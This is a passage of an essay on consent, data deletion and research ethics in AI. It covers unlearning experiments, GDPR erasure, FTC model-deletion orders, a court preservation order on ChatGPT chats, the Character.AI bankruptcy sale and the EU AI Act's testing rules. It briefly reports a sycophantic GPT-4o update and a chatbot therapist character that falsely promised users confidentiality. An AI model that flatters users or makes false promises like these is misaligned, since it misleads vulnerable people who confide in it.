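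Unlearning methods have done worse in tests that go beyond ordinary use. *MUSE* (Weijia Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on models that had learned from Harry Potter books or news articles. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word recitation, but only one avoided serious leaks about whether a text had been in the training data. The methods often made the models worse in general, and they worked poorly when requests came one after another, as deletion requests do.

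A more direct test of whether a model still holds information is to try to recover it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it takes less memory to run. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, the figure rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values they would have had without it. Someone who quantises a model to run it on a cheap computer might therefore restore the knowledge without meaning to.

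Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used several methods to make models forget a set of facts, then briefly retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. Nobody could infer the second group from the first, so correct answers had to come from information left in the weights. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts learned during their main training, which strongly suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

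*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, reports a more promising result. They first suppressed an ability in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate the suppressed model. The copy learned the model's behavior but seemed not to inherit the suppressed ability. On small language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted attempts to recover the ability as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. The method could be worthwhile for removing a whole subject, such as how to make a weapon, but it takes too much computing to be worthwhile for removing one person's chats.

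These experiments mostly concern facts that a model learned well enough to answer questions about. A single conversation normally leaves a much weaker trace, so hiding it may be enough in practice, particularly if the company never releases the weights. But a company that has made a model stop repeating something should tell the person that, not call it deletion.

### What European law gives a person who changes their mind

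Under the GDPR, a company must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so the law treats past uses much as the biobanks do. People can also demand that a company erase their data in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, or when the company used it unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair.

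The right to withdraw consent does not help most chatbot users, because most developers rely on legitimate interests, not consent, as their legal basis for using personal data. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. A successful objection is also grounds for having the data erased.

Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not, because it stores only learned relationships between fragments of words. On this view, people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but have no rights over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December. It held that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if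 the likelihood of extracting that data, or of identifying people from it, is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. The Board added that regulators may order a company to erase an unlawfully built dataset or even the model.

The Board's position is more convincing, given what Nasr and colleagues extracted. It also gives developers a sensible incentive to prevent memorisation, since those that do can keep their models. But the man would have to show that his conversations can be recovered from a model whose weights he cannot inspect, or persuade a regulator to look.

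Companies have responded to such demands by blocking output. The privacy group noyb complained in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything ChatGPT might say about the person.

### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies destroy the model itself. For example, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, found that it had kept them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users'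 pictures.

The next year the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms it had built from the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

Deleting the model solves the technical problem completely, because nobody then has to find one person's influence in it. It also removes the incentive to collect data first and apologise later. But a user cannot ask for it. The FTC uses it against companies that it accuses of breaking the law, and these orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the remedy was proportionate. Destroying a small company's face recognition is also much easier than destroying a model that a billion people rely on. A regulator would probably hesitate to destroy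 such a model because its developer had mishandled some chats, so the remedy is least credible against the largest developers.

### When a court keeps what users delete

Even deletion of the stored record, the most dependable form of withdrawal on offer, can fail for reasons outside the company's control. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. She was handling the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers had brought against the company. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats, and nobody could check once OpenAI had destroyed them.

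The order covered consumer chats, including deleted and temporary ones. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose agreements required OpenAI to store nothing, so once again the customers with bargaining power kept their protection. OpenAI said it was storing the material separately and that only a small legal and security team could open it. It appealed the order and lost. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case to argue for people's privacy, but the judge refused.

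OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but the material already saved stayed available for the lawsuit. Separately, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, despite its objection that 99.99 percent of them were irrelevant to the case.

The publishers had a fair argument, since courts cannot work if parties destroy evidence, and the GDPR makes an exception for legal claims. But the order was broad, because it suspended deletion for hundreds of millions of people to catch a few. A random sample of deleted chats might have answered the publishers' question. OpenAI states on its current help page that it may keep deleted chats for legal reasons. Before May 2025, very few readers would have taken such a phrase to mean everyone's chats.

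### The sale of Character.AI

A company's bankruptcy can override users' choices more permanently, because the chats then belong to someone else. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In November it chose a first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million for the platform and its data. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that, according to court filings, the agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use or transfer the information.

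The data in the Character.ai sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The offer came to less than 50 cents per account, including the brand and the AI models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent.

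The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives the main objections of forty-two attorneys general. The buyer would not have to honour requests to opt out or delete data, and it could sell the chats again. Many users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and Character.AI had attached risk scores to users it flagged. Its privacy policy had stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that one of the company's therapist characters promised consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

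The objections had some effect. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. American bankruptcy law provides for such an ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data against its own privacy policy.

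On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running and that the chats are moving so that people can still reach their accounts and characters. It also says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

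Leaving out minors' accounts is a major concession, although it presumably will not protect children who gave a false age. The company's argument about continuity is also reasonable. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and destroying everything would ignore their wishes just as selling everything ignores the wishes of the rest. But users who want to keep talking to a character have not agreed to let an investment firm's company train new models on what they said. Character.AI announced no terms on such training or on whether the buyer must honour deletion requests.

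Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models, because they may have been trained on data the company had no right to use. If so, the buyer would acquire the kind of model that the FTC made Everalbum destroy. The remedy for the chats is simpler. Character.AI can still contact its users, and before the sale closes, which it expects around 31 December, it could ask each of them whether to transfer or delete their chat history.

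The same could happen to users of larger services. OpenAI tells users that it does not sell their data, but its European privacy policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, "along with other assets".

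## Who must make sure that consent is real?

Under the Nuremberg Code, everyone who starts, directs or works on an experiment must personally check the quality of the subjects' consent. Almost nobody in AI development has such a duty. If a court approves the sale of Character.AI, for example, the buyer will own the conversations of millions of people without asking any of them. Developers usually leave consent to a terms-of-service page, a vendor or a review board, and sometimes nobody deals with it.

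### How a personal duty became paperwork

The Nuremberg judges did not forbid doctors from delegating the task of getting consent. A doctor could send a nurse to ask for consent but would still be responsible if the nurse did it badly.

Sedenberg and Hoffmann trace how American institutions came to handle this kind of responsibility with forms. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, was about to open a research hospital. Its medical board wanted doctors to explain each study in terms the patient could follow and note the conversation on the patient's chart, and it required a signature only for unusual hazards. The hospital's lawyer, Edward Rourke, spent over a decade pushing for legal documents that would protect the institute from liability. In 1966 the Surgeon General told outside institutions with public health grants to keep evidence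 of informed consent but did not explain what consent should include, so a signed form was enough whether or not the patient had understood it.

A click on "I agree" proves only that someone pressed a button. A developer could cheaply find out more by asking 1,000 randomly chosen users whose chats it trains on whether they know about the training. If 600 said no, the notice would have failed, and under the Code the manager in charge would have to fix it or stop using those chats.

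Contractors make the duty easier to lose, because the developer may never hear whether the vendor explained the risks to its workers.

Developers can also use a commercial review board, which reviews studies for a fee. These boards vary in quality. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel and submitted a plan to test the gel on people. Two boards rejected the plan, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it. Reviewers need to be paid, and McKee thinks that ethics committees should pay their members, but a board that depends on fees has a reason not to reject studies. Under the Code, a surgeon who used the gel could not have relied on Coast's approval as a defense.

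### What ethics review reaches

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, counted how many AI papers mention consent, independent ethical review or pay. Of 9,556 papers published at two conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, between 2021 and 2023, 838 involved new data from people. About 26 percent of those 838 mentioned independent ethical review, 25 percent mentioned pay and 18 percent mentioned consent.

At NeurIPS, 54 percent of the papers mentioned review and 44 percent mentioned consent, compared with 10 percent and under 3 percent (roughly 14 of 530 papers) at AAAI. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about ethical review and pay, which probably explains part of the gap. If so, a conference can change what researchers report by asking them about it.

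Two limits of the count do little to excuse a rate below 3 percent. Some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, and the count includes people who only labelled data, whom many researchers don't regard as subjects.

Ethics committees also miss a lot of AI research because of how institutions designed them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of these committees, draws on eight interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It reports that members are often volunteers without training in AI. Committees traditionally consider only research on human subjects, and many guidelines exempt studies of publicly available data. Committees also review a project only once, before it begins, although some harms appear later. The workshops took place in May 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so committees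 may know more about AI now, but the rules they apply still limit what they review.

Under American regulations, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge as risks of a study. Stanford University set up a separate Ethics and Society Review board in 2020 to consider such effects.

Outsiders know rather little about companies' own review boards. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013 and Google DeepMind a review committee since 2019. After the dispute over its emotion study, Facebook built its own process, which gives staff several chances to flag a project for closer review. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, corporate committees tend to have more resources than academic ones, and some have tried considering effects on society. But many publish neither their procedures nor their decisions, and they bind outside experts with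 strict confidentiality agreements. In extreme cases, this secrecy has made university partners suspicious.

Research subjects cannot tell whether a secretive committee does its work well. A committee can also check only the projects it receives, and OpenAI did not report approval from any review board for its analysis of ChatGPT conversations.

### Europe's rule for testing AI on people

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's 2024 AI Act are the closest legal counterpart to the Code. They cover temporary tests of "high-risk" AI on people outside a laboratory, before the system goes on the market. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, mark exams, assess credit or help decide who receives welfare benefits. The European Commission's *Recital 141* gives the possible consequences for individuals as the reason for requiring consent.

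Suppose a company in Lyon wants to try an unreleased system on real job applicants. It must register the test and send a plan to the national authority for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The test may normally last up to six months.

The company must then obtain each applicant's "freely-given informed consent". *Article 61*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to tell her the nature and aims of the test, how long she will take part, what inconvenience to expect and whom to contact. It must also explain how she can ask for the system's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded. She may refuse, or leave at any time, "without any resulting detriment and without having to provide any justification". The company must date and document her consent and give her a copy.

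The ban on detriment protects a job applicant more than the Common Rule does. If the applicant refuses, the company has to consider her for the job some other way and may not hold the refusal against her. The Common Rule protects only benefits a person is already entitled to, and a job applicant is not entitled to the job.

If she leaves the test, she can demand that the company delete her personal data immediately and permanently. Her withdrawal does not affect activities the company has already carried out, according to the version of Article 60 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Biobanks make a similar compromise, but with a weaker right to deletion.

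The Act is weaker than the Code on hazards and on responsibility. Point 1 of the Code requires disclosure of hazards, while Article 61 of the Act mentions only inconvenience. The Act also lets the developer and the organisation using the system divide their roles by contract, so an employer's personnel office could ask for consent to a test it did not design. The developer remains liable for damage during the test, but the Act does not require each person involved to check that applicants understood.

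#### The exceptions

Police may test a system without the subjects' consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. The exception has a practical basis, since a system for spotting suspects would be hard to test on suspects who had agreed. But these subjects have the least power to refuse, and the judges at Nuremberg wrote their rule in response to abuses by a state.

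The consent rule also does not automatically apply inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised programme in which companies develop new systems with a regulator's help. There, the regulator and the company agree on the safeguards.

#### The 2026 amendments

The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and an amended version entered into force on 27 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation extended Article 60 to AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It also added *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. The consent rules also apply to these tests, but the system's decisions need not be reversible, presumably because a car's braking cannot be undone.

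Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms this date for Article 60. The amendments did not change this date, but they postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The mismatch seems to have a perverse effect, because a company that runs a careful trial before selling its system would have more duties to applicants than one that skips the trial. Until December 2027, the company in Lyon can sell its system without meeting the high-risk requirements. Article 60 covers only tests before a system reaches the market, so employers could then use the system on applicants without asking for consent under the Act. Applicants would still have their data protection rights.

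#### What the articles leave out

Most of the practices in AI development that raise questions of consent fall outside Articles 60 and 61.

| Practice | Why the articles do not normally apply |
|---|---|
| Training a model on users' chats | The company collects data but does not test a system on the user |
| A/B tests of a general chatbot | A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 60 ends at release |
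| A university experiment like the one on Reddit | The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research |
| Paid red-teaming and rating | Workers normally try out the model in a test environment |
| Recording employees to train agents | Recording people's work is not a test of AI on them |

Employees gain some protection, because a company in Europe that wanted to test unreleased software for assessing its staff would need their consent and could not punish anyone who refused.

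### Signing away the right to sue

A person whose consent was defective may need to go to court. The Common Rule protects that option by banning waivers of legal rights, which it calls "exculpatory language", from consent forms.

Terms of service for AI products commonly contain this kind of language. OpenAI's terms for American consumers that took effect in December 2024 limited the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Customers had to settle disputes through private arbitration and could not bring class actions, although they could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

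A user on the free plan who was harmed by the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o during the April 2025 A/B test could recover at most $100 under those terms and would have to bring her claim alone. She would also need to discover that she had been in a test. Courts do not always enforce such limits, especially for serious injuries, but few people would hire a lawyer to challenge them.

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. NBC News reported that the company denied responsibility and cited the limitation of liability in its terms.

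An arbitration clause is milder than a waiver, because the customer keeps her claim and loses only the choice of where to bring it. Companies also have a fair argument for limiting liability, since a free product with a billion users will sometimes give someone a bad recipe, and no company could afford unlimited claims for that. The argument is much weaker when the company has deliberately changed the product for some users to see what happens. A developer could keep its ordinary liability limits but not apply them to experiments. That would bring it close to the Common Rule, and would cost little if its tests are as safe as it believes.

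### Alternatives to individual consent

Some scholars would rely less on the individual's agreement and more on an institution that protects people whether or not they read the terms. The American law professor Ryan Calo made an early proposal of this kind in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), suggesting that companies set up small internal committees to vet their research on consumers, much as universities vet research on human subjects.

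Such a committee might have helped with the GPT‑4o update. A psychologist on it could have asked why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and taken the expert testers' unease more seriously. The committee would have needed the power to stop the release. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, as Google did by 2016, starts about 40 every working day, so a committee could not examine them all closely. It could approve harmless types of test in bulk, such as changes to a button, and study the few that alter how a chatbot treats people. The secrecy that the Ada Lovelace Institute found is a harder problem, because if an internal board publishes nothing, users have to trust the company that is experimenting on them.

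The idea of **consent to governance** comes from research on biobanks. In *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* (2015), Sebastiaan Boers and colleagues argue that donors who cannot foresee future studies can still agree to a system for choosing them. Similarly, chatbot users could agree to let an independent committee that includes some users decide on new uses of their chats. Under such a system, Facebook would have needed the committee's approval before using conversations with Meta's AI to personalise ads.

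Governance by a standing committee suits training better than any other proposal. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that developers keep retraining and adapting their models, so even well-informed consent becomes less valid over time. A committee can respond to these changes, whereas a user's click to accept terms in 2025 cannot. But the committee would have to be independent, and its rules would have to bind anyone who bought the company. At present the developer writes the terms, interprets them and can change them, and calling this arrangement governance would not improve it.

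Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, argue for a duty of loyalty, under which a company that holds people's data would have to act in their best interests whatever terms they had accepted. The duty would clearly forbid testing which tone keeps lonely users talking longest, and it would protect the large majority who never read terms. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to a similar proposal in 2019, that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on using customers' data in ways the customers would not choose. The duty is also vague about training, which may help users in general a little while exposing one of them to a small risk. And a loyal company could still decide everything for its users, while the Code leaves the decision to the person concerned.

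Daniel Solove, another American privacy scholar, has criticised "privacy self-management", the American practice of giving people notices and choices and leaving them to protect themselves. In *Murky Consent* (2024) he argues that consent to the use of personal data is nearly always doubtful and that the law should treat it that way. Under his proposal, clicking "agree" would give a company only a weak, limited licence, which regulators could overrule. The company would also owe a duty of loyalty and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

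His view fits the evidence that few people read long terms. It is less convincing for someone who joins a testing group after reading a page of risks and passing a quiz. If her consent carried no more legal weight than a careless click, developers would have little reason to offer the quiz. A sliding scale would work better, giving companies a stronger licence the better they can show that their users understood.

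**Agreement by a group** can give people bargaining power that they lack as individuals. Besides its contract with the film studios, the American actors' union has negotiated agreements on AI voices with two companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. These agreements let actors choose whether to take part. Pistilli and Trevelin question how much protection these deals give. Communities can also hold data jointly. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers to build speech recognition for their language, and it has refused to give the recordings to outside companies. McKee explains that many Indigenous communities fear that technology companies will use such technology to exploit their members.

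Groups like these work because they have members and someone to speak for them. The moderators of r/changemyview could have refused the Zurich experiment for their forum. But nobody represents the users of ChatGPT, who have little in common beyond the product, and a body claiming to speak for all of them could hardly get a mandate. Collective agreement is much more promising for data workers and employees.

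### Would stricter consent slow down safety research?

Critics of research rules can point to cases where the rules did harm. In the mid-2000s, hospitals in Michigan cut infections in intensive care by having doctors follow a short checklist, with steps such as washing their hands, when inserting a tube into a large vein. Patients were unlikely to object to these steps. But in 2007 the federal office that enforces the Common Rule found that the project had lacked proper ethical review and patients' consent, and the researchers stopped collecting data for a time. The office relented a few months later.

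AI safety research could suffer in similar ways. Developers release new models every few months, so a study that waits half a year for a committee may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Many researchers already think that American review boards care more about procedure than ethics, as McKee acknowledges. A company facing forms and delays might decide not to study whether its chatbot makes people lonely. Nobody requires the study, so the chatbot would stay on sale and the public would lose the findings.

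This is a good argument against slow committees, but it applies to less safety research than it seems to. Much of that research tests only the model, for example by checking whether it will explain how to build a weapon, and needs consent only from the people paid to do the testing. Monitoring for fraud is also not an experiment on the people who commit it. Where researchers do study people, they have been able to ask for consent, as in the trial by OpenAI and MIT.

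Some studies would still be harder to run. People in a mental health crisis are unlikely to volunteer, and they may be the ones a sycophantic chatbot harms most. In such cases, an independent board could waive consent, provided the researchers told people afterwards. A board could also approve a standard design once and let researchers reuse it for each new model, which would cut the wait for approval to days. When a developer claims that a safety study cannot wait even that long, the deadline is usually its own release date, which it can postpone.
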